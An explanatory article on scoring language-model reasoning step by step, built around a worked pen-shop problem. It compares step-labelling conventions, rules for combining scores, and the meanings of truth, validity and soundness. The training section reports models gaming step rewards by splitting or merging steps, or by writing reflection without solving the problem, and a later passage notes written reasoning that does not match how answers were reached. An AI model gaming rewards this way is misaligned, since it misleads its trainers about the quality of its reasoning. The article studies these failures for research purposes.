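# Scoring reasoning by parts when sentences depend on one another

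## How reasoning came to be scored sentence by sentence

Given a problem with several parts, a language model usually writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working is called a chain of reasoning, and the unit people score within it, usually one sentence, is called a step. Developers score steps because a model can reach a right answer through a wrong step, or a wrong answer after mostly good working. Scoring steps is difficult because later sentences depend on earlier ones, so one mistake near the start can put false numbers into most of what follows.

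A small word problem shows how this happens. A shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pens. Twenty pens break, and the shop sells the rest at 2 dollars each. It also pays for three deliveries at 5 dollars each. How much money does it have left? Suppose a model answers in five steps:

- S1: 12 × 8 = 86.
- S2: 86 − 20 = 66.
- S3: 66 × 2 = 132.
- S4: 3 × 5 = 15.
- S5: 132 − 15 = 117.

The right answer is 137 dollars. The model got 12 × 8 wrong (it is 96) and did everything else properly.

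An outcome reward is a single score for the final answer, shared by all the steps. Here that score is zero, so S4 gets the same zero as S1 even though S4 is true. A process reward model is a second model, trained to score each step in a chain of reasoning. It usually takes the question and all the steps so far as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the latest step. The input doesn't mark which earlier steps the latest one uses.

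### The first step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems much like the one about pens. Annotators read each model-written solution beside a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The researchers then labeled each step by whether the steps so far were correct, so every step from the first major mistake onward counted as incorrect. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. Under this rule, all five steps about the pens are incorrect, including S4.

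The two approaches had nearly equal error rates on final answers, 22.3 percent for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions and 23.5 percent for one trained on final answers alone. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with a right final answer, 12.4 percent still contained a wrong step when the model was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) on final answers, compared with 3.8 percent for a model trained with step labels. These figures rest on noisy human ratings, so the direction of the difference is believable but its size is much less certain. The 12.4 percent falls to 2.1 percent if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 22.8 percent if one rater is enough.

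Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI moved to competition problems and collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Their dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, in the phase that produced most of the data, stopped at the first negative one. The researchers had them stop there to keep the comparison with outcome feedback simple, since the step labels then added only the location of the first mistake in a failed solution. They also wanted to limit the labelling work, because a labeller without an answer key already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct.

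The resulting scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of test problems when choosing among 1,860 attempts at each, more than either an outcome-trained scorer or a simple majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9 percent, against 63.8 for the outcome-trained scorer and 61.3 for the vote. Because the two scorers had been trained on different sets of solutions, the team also ran a smaller experiment on identical solutions, using a large scorer instead of people to label them. Training on step labels again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of assigning credit, the share of reward or penalty given to one step, because an outcome-trained scorer has to infer where a failed solution went wrong.

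A PRM800K labeller given the pens example would mark S1 negative and move on to the next solution, leaving S2 to S5 unlabelled. PRM800K, the best-known collection of step labels, therefore has almost no labels for sentences that come after a mistake.

### Where the scores come from now

Human labels are expensive, and much of the work since 2023 has gone into replacing them. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts labelling methods into human annotation, automatic labelling and mixtures of the two.

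The most common automatic method uses rollouts. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often those continuations reach the right answer. The Qwen team at Alibaba used eight continuations per step and found that the best rule was to count a step as correct if any of the eight succeeded. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this measures how likely a step is to lead to a right answer, not whether the step itself is correct. In S1, for example, the false sentence "12 × 8 = 86" goes into the training data as correct if even one continuation corrects the product to 96.

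Another method asks a language model to judge each step directly. A single judgment is unreliable, so Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, ran 16 independent checks and took the majority verdict on each step. On 788 steps that they also labelled by hand, the majority verdict matched their labels 89 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a single check. Giving the judge the correct final answer produced a slightly worse scorer than voting, because the judge then tended to pass flawed steps in solutions that reached that answer and fail good steps in solutions that didn't. Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025), in *SPARE*, instead give the judge a full reference solution and have it match each step to the relevant parts of the reference, the question and the model's other steps.

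Some groups want a more reliable check than a model's opinion. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its training labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) use fixed rules to check the steps in assessing medical studies for risk of bias, where written guidelines set the criteria. Other groups want to spend less on labels, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses neither step labels nor known answers.

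The scorers have changed too. The model in *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes an analysis of each step and runs a short program to check it before giving a verdict. But these researchers still don't judge the steps after the first mistake on their own merits. Zhao and colleagues set the rollout estimate of each later step to zero. Zhang and colleagues delete those steps from the training data, arguing that "their validity becomes irrelevant after an error occurs".

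### Three uses that pull apart

Whether those later steps matter depends on what the scores are for. People use the scores to find mistakes, choose among several answers, and train models.

The standard test for finding mistakes is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions. For each one, the scorer must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Once a mistake is located, a model can also use it as the starting point for a second attempt. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model rewrites a solution from its lowest-scoring step onward. With scores based on the model's internal routing of computation, the method raised average accuracy on three small models by 4.5 to 4.8 points over a single attempt. In the pens example, it would restart at S1 and rewrite all five steps, although S4 needed no repair.

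In best-of-N selection, the model produces N solutions and the scorer picks the best. Zhang and colleagues trained scorers on three kinds of labels and found that their ranking on this task was the reverse of their ranking at finding mistakes. At finding mistakes, human labels did best with a ProcessBench score of 56.5, followed by a model judge with 46.5 and rollouts with 40.1. (The score is out of 100 and balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on correct ones.) In best-of-8 selection, human labels reached 64.9 percent, the model judge 65.3 and rollouts 65.9. These figures are close together and all below the 66.2 percent that a majority vote achieved, so the reversal alone is weak evidence. The team's explanation makes it more convincing. Best-of-N counts only final answers, and models often reach right answers through wrong steps, so overlooking bad steps doesn't lower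 a scorer's result. Four publicly released scorers were largely grading the answer, giving their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions.

Flaws in a score matter most in training, because the model adapts to whatever the score rewards. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward that gave 40 percent of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60 percent to the scorer's overall verdict. The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. In the pens example, four of the five steps are correct taken singly, a share of 80 percent. Splitting S5 into five trivial steps would raise that to eight of nine, or 89 percent, with the answer still wrong. Under a different reward, which divided by the number of steps, the model packed whole solutions into a single step. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a model trained on the sum of its step rewards learned to produce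 steps of reflection and never solve the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using learned step scores as the main training reward, since a model can exploit their flaws without reasoning any better.

Step scores have still helped in training when researchers used them sparingly. *ScalePRM* reports its best result from a reward that used only the scorer's final verdict, reached after it had checked every step. Training with this reward gave an average of 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 43.9 percent for training on known answers. In a comparison on three of those benchmarks, the team also withheld the penalty from steps marked correct in failed solutions, and the reward from steps marked incorrect in successful ones, which raised the average from 41.1 to 44.0 percent.

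### From many scores to one

Training and choosing between solutions usually require one number per solution, so the step scores have to be combined by some rule. Suppose a scorer gives solution A, the one about the pens, 0.1 for S1 and 0.9 for each of the other steps. A competing solution, B, has ten steps that each score 0.75.

| Rule | How it works | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the scores, divide by the number of steps | 0.74 | 0.75 | B, barely |
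| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.10 | 0.75 | B |
| Product | Multiply all the scores | 0.066 | 0.056 | A |
| Stop at the first mistake | Share of steps before the first score below 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 | B |
| Geometric mean | Product, corrected for the number of steps | 0.58 | 0.75 | B |
| Last step | Take the final score | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |

The product is higher for the solution with the glaring mistake because the other solution is twice as long. Lightman and colleagues still used the product, interpreting it as the probability that every step is correct. They noted its slight bias against long solutions but found that it made little difference to their results, which were 78.2 percent with the product and 77.6 percent with the minimum.

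The better rule for combining step scores depends partly on how the scores were produced. Zhang and colleagues argue that the product and the minimum suit scores that estimate whether each step is correct. Rollout scores are forecasts of the final result and depend on one another, so multiplying them makes no sense, and the last one already covers the whole solution. Their tests supported this. The last score worked best for scorers trained on rollouts and worst for those trained on human or model judgments.

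The rule for combining step scores can change which reasoning a system selects even when accuracy hardly changes. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, kept the solutions and their step scores fixed and changed only the rule. With a scorer from the Qwen team, the product and the geometric mean picked different solutions on 216 of 500 competition problems, but got 372 and 369 answers right, respectively. On 500 grade-school problems, they picked different solutions 121 times and both got 447 answers right. For scorers that check reasoning about images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found that the geometric mean was the best or close to the best of five rules, and that the share of correct steps and the position of the first error were generally not far behind.

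All these rules treat the solution as a list. The average, the minimum and the product ignore the order of the steps. Stopping at the first mistake depends on order, but only the order in which the steps were written. If the model had worked out the delivery cost first, S4 would have come before the mistake and earned credit, even though the reasoning would have been the same.

### The five sentences as a graph

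What the list leaves out is which steps use which. A premise is an earlier step, or a part of the question, that a step needs in order to follow. S2 needs the 86 from S1 and the 20 broken pens from the question. S4 needs only the question. A dependency graph draws the steps as points, with an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. Leaving out the parts of the question, the graph for the pens is:

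S1 → S2 → S3 → S5 ← S4

An ancestor of a step is any step from which one can reach it by following the arrows. S1 is an ancestor of S2, S3 and S5 but not of S4, so the error in S1 cannot affect the delivery cost, wherever in the solution the model writes that cost.

The number of wrong sentences among the five depends on the method of checking. S1 is the only native mistake, a step that is wrong in itself. S2 correctly subtracts 20 from 86, but the shop never had 66 pens to sell. A teacher who checks the arithmetic line by line will find one wrong sentence. Comparing each line with the correct working gives four, and the labelling rule of 2022 gives five.

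## Four things a sentence's score can mean

Methods of checking disagree about how many of the five sentences about the pens are wrong because they check different properties. A score for a single step can track any of these four:

- Truth: whether the step is a correct statement about the situation in the question, however the model arrived at it.
- Validity: whether the step follows from its premises, true or not.
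- Soundness: whether the step is valid and all its premises are sound as well. The facts given in the question count as sound, so the checking has somewhere to stop.
- Contribution: how much the step helps the solution reach the right answer.

The table applies all four meanings to the pens example. For contribution, suppose the model reaches 137 dollars in 90 of 100 attempts when it starts from the question alone. The last column gives invented figures for how often it would reach 137 dollars if it continued from each step.

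| Step | True? | Valid? | Sound? | Chance of reaching 137 from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: 12 × 8 = 86 | No | No | No | 30% |
| S2: 86 − 20 = 66 | No | Yes | No | 20% |
| S3: 66 × 2 = 132 | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| S4: 3 × 5 = 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| S5: 132 − 15 = 117 | No | Yes | No | 0% |
| Steps marked right | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | |

The equation 86 − 20 = 66 is true on its own, but the table counts S2 as false because in this solution it is a claim about the shop, which has 76 pens left to sell. A scorer that treats each step as a bare equation is checking something close to validity.

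Truth and soundness give the same marks here, so they are easy to confuse. In arithmetic, a sound step is always true, but a true step can be unsound, as a later example shows. In everyday reasoning, a sound step may be false, because premises often make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sarah, who puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. A model might assign a probability of 0.85 to the claim that she is going for an evening run.

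*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey by Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), calls contribution "utility" and describes two common readings of it. Some researchers ask whether the step belongs to a correct solution, and of the five sentences only S4 does. Others estimate the chance of a right answer from that point on, as the rollout method does. On that reading S1 gets the highest score of the five, although it is the only sentence with a slip, because the model still has the most chances to correct it. S4 gets 10 percent because the 86 is still there. The change in this estimate from one step to the next is more informative. The largest drop, from 90 to 30 percent, is at S1, and the change at S4 is zero.

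In classical logic, anything follows from an impossible premise, so even 86 − 20 = 5 would count as valid given the premise 12 × 8 = 86. To judge validity, graders need a narrower test of whether the step takes its numbers from its premises and carries out its own operation correctly.

### Published names for the same distinctions

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, applied this narrower test to GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. They represented multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a number-selection task as graphs of intermediate values. For each value the model wrote, they checked whether it was correct and whether the model had computed it correctly from the values before it. A value is "fully correct" if it and all its ancestors pass both checks. A "local error" is a faulty computation from correct inputs, and a "propagation error"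 is a correct computation from at least one wrong input. A "restoration error" is a correct value produced by a faulty computation.

Taken literally, these definitions don't cover every case. If the model had written 86 − 20 = 56, the input, the computation and the result would all be wrong, and the step would fit none of the categories.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) closes that gap with three labels. A step with its own miscalculation or logical flaw is a "native error", whether or not its premises are correct. A logically valid step with at least one incorrect premise is an "accumulation error". A step is correct if it has no error of its own and all its premises are correct. These labels have to be assigned in order along the graph. For example, neither S3 nor its only premise, S2,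 contains a slip, and S3 is an accumulation error only because S2 already is one.

You et al. divide native mistakes further. Their example is an algebra problem in which the model takes three unsound steps. It first copies 2/5 from the question as 3/5, which is an "ungrounded" step. It then derives 5x = 9x − 20 from x/(3x − 7) = 3/5, which is "invalid" because the last number should be 21. Finally, it solves the faulty equation correctly and gets x = 5, which is a "propagated" error.

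| Kind of step | Mukherjee and colleagues | Dziri and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | Correct | Fully correct | Sound |
| Native mistake, misreading the question | Native error | No separate name | Ungrounded |
| Native mistake, faulty inference from right inputs | Native error | Local error | Invalid |
| Inherited mistake | Accumulation error | Propagation error | Propagated error |
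| True value from a faulty computation | Native error | Restoration error | Invalid |

Other writers use the same words differently. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines validity as whether the reasoning is "a sound line of reasoning", which merges two of the four properties. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some researchers call a step valid only if it follows from earlier steps, while others require only that it not contradict them. "The shop is in Paris" would pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one. You et al. point out in a footnote that a claim that doesn't follow from the premises need not be false.

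The survey also lists coherence, which concerns missing premises. If the model jumped from S1 to 66 × 2 = 132, a reader would wonder where the 66 came from. Lee and Hockenmaier would call the jump incoherent but valid, because the reader can work out the missing subtraction. How much a solution may leave out is partly a matter of taste, and they note that two groups of annotators disagreed about whether certain obvious steps were necessary.

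These distinctions affect which scorer to use. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published results for scorers that had judged both whether steps matched the given information and whether they followed logically. They found only a weak correlation between the two abilities. One off-the-shelf model did well on the first task but scored more than 10 points below general language models on the second.

### Labels after the first mistake

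The difference between validity and soundness matters to annotators once a solution contains an error. For *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026), four team members labeled about 700 steps in logic and arithmetic problems. They agreed on 87.3 percent of labels, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42, partly because wrong steps were rare. Most disagreements were about steps after an initial error. In one solution, the model dropped a pair of parentheses and then evaluated the altered expression correctly, and it is unclear whether such later steps should be labeled correct.

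The team resolved this by keeping each solution only up to its first incorrect step. The remaining labels are cleaner, but S4 gets no label, as it would in PRM800K. The rule also removes any later step that corrects the mistake, so a scorer trained on such data has no examples of corrections.

A second convention labels later steps by what they build on. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts any step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect, so its labels measure soundness. It explicitly rejects "error carried forward", the school practice of giving marks for correct work on a wrong number, because only an entirely correct solution earns full points in the mathematics competitions it draws on.

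*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents, models that use tools such as search engines. Steps that depend on a mistake get a score of −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to an independent subtask. With this rule, pairs of annotators agreed on 89.1 percent of steps, with a kappa of 0.767, well above the 0.42 for logic and arithmetic. But the tasks differed, and Fan's annotators could consult official solutions and three models' labels, so the rule may explain only part of the gap. The rule also doesn't make clear whether the penalty resumes if the agent returns to the mistake after an independent subtask, as happens when S5 uses the faulty 132 after S4. S5 would get −1 anyway for being factually wrong.

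In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, a benchmark for reasoning about audio clips, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) also record which mistake a later step inherits. If a model falsely reports a dog bark and later uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps get the label "existence error", even though the later step introduces no new error about the audio. A step that only restates the earlier claim, without using it to advance the argument, still counts as correct.

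On the pens solution, all three conventions mark S4 right and the other four steps wrong. They differ on false remarks that nothing depends on. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* used models to produce its first round of labels and instructed them to count a false aside as correct if neither a later step nor the final answer relies on it. Under that instruction, "correct" partly means harmless to the answer, which is closer to contribution than to truth.

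Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, do the opposite. They had physicists and language models find the first false statement in each of 237 solutions to hard physics questions, even if that statement was irrelevant or later corrected. If a solution misreads a height R as 2R in step 2, and a separate error in step 7 causes the wrong answer, the label goes to step 2. They chose this rule to avoid asking annotators which mistake caused the wrong answer, a judgment they considered less reliable. Even this simpler task was difficult. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on the exact step.

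Projects that aim to fix a model's behavior tend to ignore repaired mistakes. *InT* (2026) has a model look for the first "critical" error, and an error doesn't count if a later step corrects or disputes it. *STEPS* (2026) tells the labelling model to identify root causes and leave out mistakes that follow from them. *SIRCA* (2026), which traces failures in agents, keeps more of the history by giving steps roles such as error origin, error propagation, error manifestation and recovered error.

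The label "incorrect" can therefore mean that a step is false, that it rests on something false, or that it made the answer worse. Combining datasets with different labeling conventions means training a scorer on a mixture of these meanings.

### A second slip that restores the true value

Suppose the model gets S1 wrong as before but then writes 86 − 20 = 76. The shop does have 76 pens left, so the two errors cancel. The remaining steps are 76 × 2 = 152, 3 × 5 = 15 and 152 − 15 = 137, which is the right answer.

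The new S2 is true, but it is also invalid and unsound. It contributes more than any other sentence because it leads the solution back to the correct answer. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks, while a checker who follows the arithmetic finds two native mistakes instead of one.

The next step, 76 × 2 = 152, is true and follows from its premise, but it is unsound because the premise is unsound. The final 137 is unsound too, since true numbers alone don't restore soundness once a chain has lost it. *Faith and Fate* defines no category that fits 76 × 2 = 152. The step isn't fully correct, because an ancestor is wrong, but it isn't any of the three kinds of error either, because its input, computation and result are all right.

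Later steps can be sound if the model repairs the error. If it writes "12 × 8 is 96, not 86, so 76 pens are left", the new step depends on the question instead of the faulty sentence, S1. Later steps then have the repair as an ancestor in the dependency graph instead of S1.

Restoration errors also raise doubts about whether the written steps produced the answer. Two errors may cancel by luck, but the model may also have remembered the answer or worked it out without writing down how. Dziri and colleagues suspected memory when they tested a model on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers and found at least one error in the working for 82.3 percent of its correct final answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a search for silent corrections of this kind in later models, which found them only in cases where the model had probably seen the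 question in training.

Knowing the right answer doesn't necessarily make a judge better at spotting solutions that reach it despite a mistake. In the physics study, 24 of the 237 solutions were of this kind. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to check the solutions with and without a certified answer. Among flawed solutions with a wrong answer, the certified answer raised the share the models caught by 30 percentage points. Among flawed solutions with a right answer, the share fell by 8 points, which could be chance with so few cases. The certified answer helped the models check the conclusion but did little to help them check the argument.

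### A total that does not exist

Reasoning in words adds a difficulty that equations hide. Suppose S2 reads "Taking the 20 broken pens from this total leaves 66." Here "this total" refers to the 86 pens in S1, but the shop never received a total of 86 pens.

Philosophers disagree about such sentences. Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that a sentence is neither true nor false if a name or description in it refers to nothing. P. F. Strawson defended a similar view in 1950 with the example of someone who calls the king of France wise when France has no king. On this view the king's existence is a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted without asserting it. One sign of a presupposition is that it survives negation, as in "Taking the 20 broken pens from this total does not leave 66", which still presupposes the total. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1905 that a sentence like the one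 about the king asserts that he exists, and is therefore false.

The choice changes the truth scores. Suppose S3 and S5 also use phrases like "these 66 pens" and "this income". On Russell's view, the solution has one true sentence and four false ones. On Frege's and Strawson's view, S4 is true, S1 is false and the other three are neither true nor false. The share of true sentences is then one in five if the scorer counts them all, or one in two if it leaves out the three without a truth value. A reader could also take "this total" to mean the 96 pens the shop actually received, which would make S2 false because 96 − 20 is not 66.

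Validity works better here, because a grader can ask what would follow if the presupposition held. If there were a total of 86 pens, taking away 20 would leave 66. Linguists use a definition of this kind, called Strawson entailment, in which one sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is true and the second's presuppositions hold. S2 is unsound because its premise S1 is unsound, whether S2 is false or has no truth value, so a grader scoring soundness doesn't have to settle that dispute. Validity and soundness are therefore safer to score than truth when a sentence refers back to an earlier mistake.

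### Assumptions and plans

Some false sentences belong in a correct argument. A model that doubts S1 could check it with a proof by contradiction, which assumes a claim in order to show that it leads to something impossible:

- C1: Suppose 12 × 8 were 86.
- C2: Then 86 would be divisible by 12.
- C3: But dividing 86 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2.
- C4: So 12 × 8 is not 86.

This argument is correct and C4 is true. But a scorer that ignores "suppose" and "would" will mark C1 and C2 false, and if it then passes the fault along the arrows, it will mark C4 unsound as well. Formal logic avoids this by recording which assumptions each line of a proof depends on. C2 then means "if 12 × 8 is 86, then 86 is divisible by 12", which is sound, and C4 no longer depends on the assumption. A dependency graph for such reasoning has to mark which premises are only assumed and where the assumption ends.

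Annotation rules for trial and error come close to this. Yeadon and colleagues do not count it as an error when a model tries an approach and abandons it, but they do count a false claim made along the way, such as an incorrect application of conservation of energy. *TrajAudit* (2026), which diagnoses failures in coding agents, is more lenient. It counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so wrong hypotheses explored before then are not errors. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing scoring methods suit such reasoning poorly, because they give low marks for both validity and utility to a wrong step that the model later corrects.

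Of the four meanings, only contribution fits a plan. "First find how many pens are left, then work out the income" is neither true nor false, and it doesn't follow from anything in the question. The calculations don't need it as a premise, since S2 follows without it. Fan and colleagues score partial plans that add no new insight as 0, and decisions that clearly reduce uncertainty about the task as +1. They need the neutral score because so much of an agent's work is trying things out. But the language models they tested as judges were poor at distinguishing neutral steps from wrong ones.

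## Whether scores for dependent sentences can be coherent

Counting false sentences in the pens solution gives four, and counting slips gives one. A short argument seems to show that no total built from separate sentence scores can match the count of slips. It has three premises, each of which looks harmless:

- Locality: a step's score depends only on that step and the question.
- Composition: the total depends only on the steps' scores.
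- One charge per mistake: the total reflects the number of native mistakes, however many later steps inherit them.

To see the clash, compare the pens solution with one that makes a new slip at almost every step.

| Step | Solution with one slip | Solution with four slips | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 12 × 8 = 86 | 12 × 8 = 86 | No |
| S2 | 86 − 20 = 66 | 86 − 20 = 56 | No |
| S3 | 66 × 2 = 132 | 56 × 2 = 122 | No |
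| S4 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Yes |
| S5 | 132 − 15 = 117 | 122 − 15 = 117 | No |

Both columns have the same truth labels and the same final answer. If a step's score is its truth label, composition makes the two totals equal. But one charge per mistake requires them to differ, because one solution contains a single native mistake and the other four. So the three premises can't all hold.

One could reply that truth is the wrong local score, since a grader can tell from "86 − 20 = 56" alone that it contains a slip. But that works only because the equation repeats its premise. Models often write "That leaves 66 pens" instead, which is a slip if the previous sentence gave 96 pens and an inherited mistake if it gave 86. Suppose every sentence carries a fixed charge, the charges add up, and the total has to equal the number of native mistakes in these four short solutions:

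| Pens received | Pens left | Native mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 76 | 0 |
| 96 | 66 | 1 |
| 86 | 66 | 1 |
| 86 | 76 | 2 |

When the second sentence gives 66 pens, the total is 1 whether the first gives 96 or 86, so "96 pens" and "86 pens" must have the same charge. When the second sentence gives 76, the totals are 0 and 2, so the two charges must differ by 2. No set of charges can meet both conditions. A method that doesn't add charges could avoid this problem by giving each sentence its own code and using the codes to look up the whole solution, but the codes would then no longer be scores in any useful sense.

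### All or nothing

One way to avoid the clash is to stop counting mistakes. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) defines a solution as correct only if every step is correct, and writes this as a product of step verdicts, each 0 or 1. Both solutions in the comparison then score 0. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for a similar reason, that a single error invalidates a proof, even though the average did slightly better in its tests. This approach is reasonable for certifying proofs but less useful for diagnosis or training, because a model that makes one mistake gets the same total as a model that makes four.

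In the ideal case, an all-or-nothing total also stays the same however the steps after a mistake are labeled. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. The paper treats every step after an incorrect one as incorrect, but allows that such a step could also count as correct, since it need not depend on everything before it.

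*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the standard error-finding test, leaves those steps unlabelled for a different reason. It gives the example of a model that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3 and then follows the rules of algebra correctly, and argues that the correctness of the later steps "may become ambiguous or debatable". But the ambiguity comes from the word "correct". The later algebra is valid but unsound, and a grader who asks about each property separately gets a clear answer to both questions.

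### Scores that assume the premises

Giving up locality is more promising. Instead of asking how likely S2 is to be sound, a scorer can ask how likely it is to be sound if S1 is. The chain rule of probability combines such scores (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(all five sound) = P(S1 sound) × P(S2 sound | S1 sound) × P(S3 sound | S2 sound) × P(S4 sound) × P(S5 sound | S3 and S4 sound)

The chain rule conditions each factor on all the earlier steps. The shorter form assumes that, once a step's premises are sound, its chance of being right doesn't depend on the other earlier steps. This is only approximately true, since a model that has done three sums correctly is more likely to get the fourth right.

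The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so each step can have its own logarithmic score and the scores add up. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build a reward model on this identity, with every score conditional on all the earlier steps. An error in S1 then lowers the score for S1 but does not change the score for S2, which is calculated on the assumption that S1 is sound.

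Suppose each step is right with probability 0.9 when its premises are sound.

| Step | Chance of being right, given sound premises | Chance of being sound |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| S3 | 0.9 | 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729 |
| S4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S5 | 0.9 | 0.729 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.590 |
| Sum | | 3.93 |
| Product | 0.590 | 0.28 |

The sum, 3.93, is the expected number of sound steps. Adding is correct even though the steps depend on one another, because expected values always add. The chance that all five are sound is 0.590, the same as the chance for S5, which can't be sound unless the other four are. Multiplying the five chances gives only 0.28, which is too low because the figures for S2, S3 and S5 already include the doubt about S1, so the product counts it four times. The product contains twelve factors of 0.9 instead of five.

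Whether multiplying step scores makes sense therefore depends on what the scorer has learned to estimate. The product that Lightman and colleagues used gives the exact chance that every step is correct only if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct. Their data fit this reading well because labellers usually stopped at the first negative step, so almost every labelled step follows steps that a labeller had accepted. After a mistake, though, the scorer has to judge steps of a kind that was rare in its training data.

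Other labels give a different kind of score. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instructs its judge to mark a paragraph 0 if it relies on an earlier incorrect one. A scorer that imitates these labels estimates soundness, and multiplying its scores would count the same doubt more than once, as in the calculation that produced 0.28.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) explains that the probability of "A and B" is not a function of the probabilities of A and B. If S1 is sound with probability 0.9 and S2 with probability 0.81, the probability that both are sound could be from 0.71 to 0.81. It is 0.81 in the pens solution only because S2 depends on S1. The total therefore can't be computed from unconditional scores alone and also requires the dependency graph.

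One can put an upper limit on the chance of a mistake without knowing how mistakes are correlated. The philosopher Patrick Suppes showed in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If each of the five steps has a 10 percent chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one is invalid is at most 50 percent.

The chain rule in its full form doesn't require mistakes to be independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks in which a model must track an exact state, such as the arrangement of a puzzle. They found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. Their upper bound on the chance of an error-free solution still holds, because it uses only the error rate at each step when all earlier steps were correct. They estimated those rates from how overall accuracy fell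 as problems got longer, rather than measuring them directly.

A scorer can also ask a model for such a rate. In one of their prompts, Yeadon and colleagues gave the model the physics problem and the earlier steps, and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the current step introduces a genuine error. This is close to the right question, although the model's answers may not be accurate.

### What validity labels keep and soundness labels lose

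If annotators can give each step only one yes-or-no label, they lose less information by recording whether the step is valid, provided they also record the dependency graph.

A step is sound exactly when it and all its ancestors are valid, so the validity labels and the graph together determine which steps are sound. We can prove this by going through the steps in the order the model wrote them. S1 can use only the question, so it is sound exactly when it is valid. Each later step is sound exactly when it is valid and all its premises are sound. Its premises come earlier, so their soundness is already known, and one pass through the solution determines whether every step is sound.

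The graph and the soundness labels do not determine which sentences are valid. The solutions with one slip and four slips have the same graph, and S4 is the only sound sentence in each. But S2, S3 and S5 are valid in the first solution and invalid in the second.

Soundness labels determine whether a step is valid unless the step has an unsound premise. A sound step is valid by definition, and an unsound step whose premises are all sound must be invalid, because nothing else could have made it unsound. But a step with an unsound premise is unsound whether or not it is valid. Three steps of the pens solution have an unsound premise, so eight patterns of validity fit the same soundness labels.

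Labels that measure soundness, such as those of Pandit and colleagues, lose this information. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also marks steps as incorrect if they build on a mistake, and as correct if they fix it or start a new error-free approach. In their labels for audio reasoning, Zhao and colleagues name the type of the original error, but they give each step only one label. If several earlier errors feed into a step, they use a fixed order of precedence to choose which one to name.

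Even correct validity labels can lead to wrong conclusions about soundness if the graph that comes with them is wrong. If an annotator left out the arrow from S3 to S5, the procedure would treat S4 as the only premise of S5. S4 is sound and S5 is valid, so the procedure would label the wrong answer, 117, as sound.

### False premises and long chains

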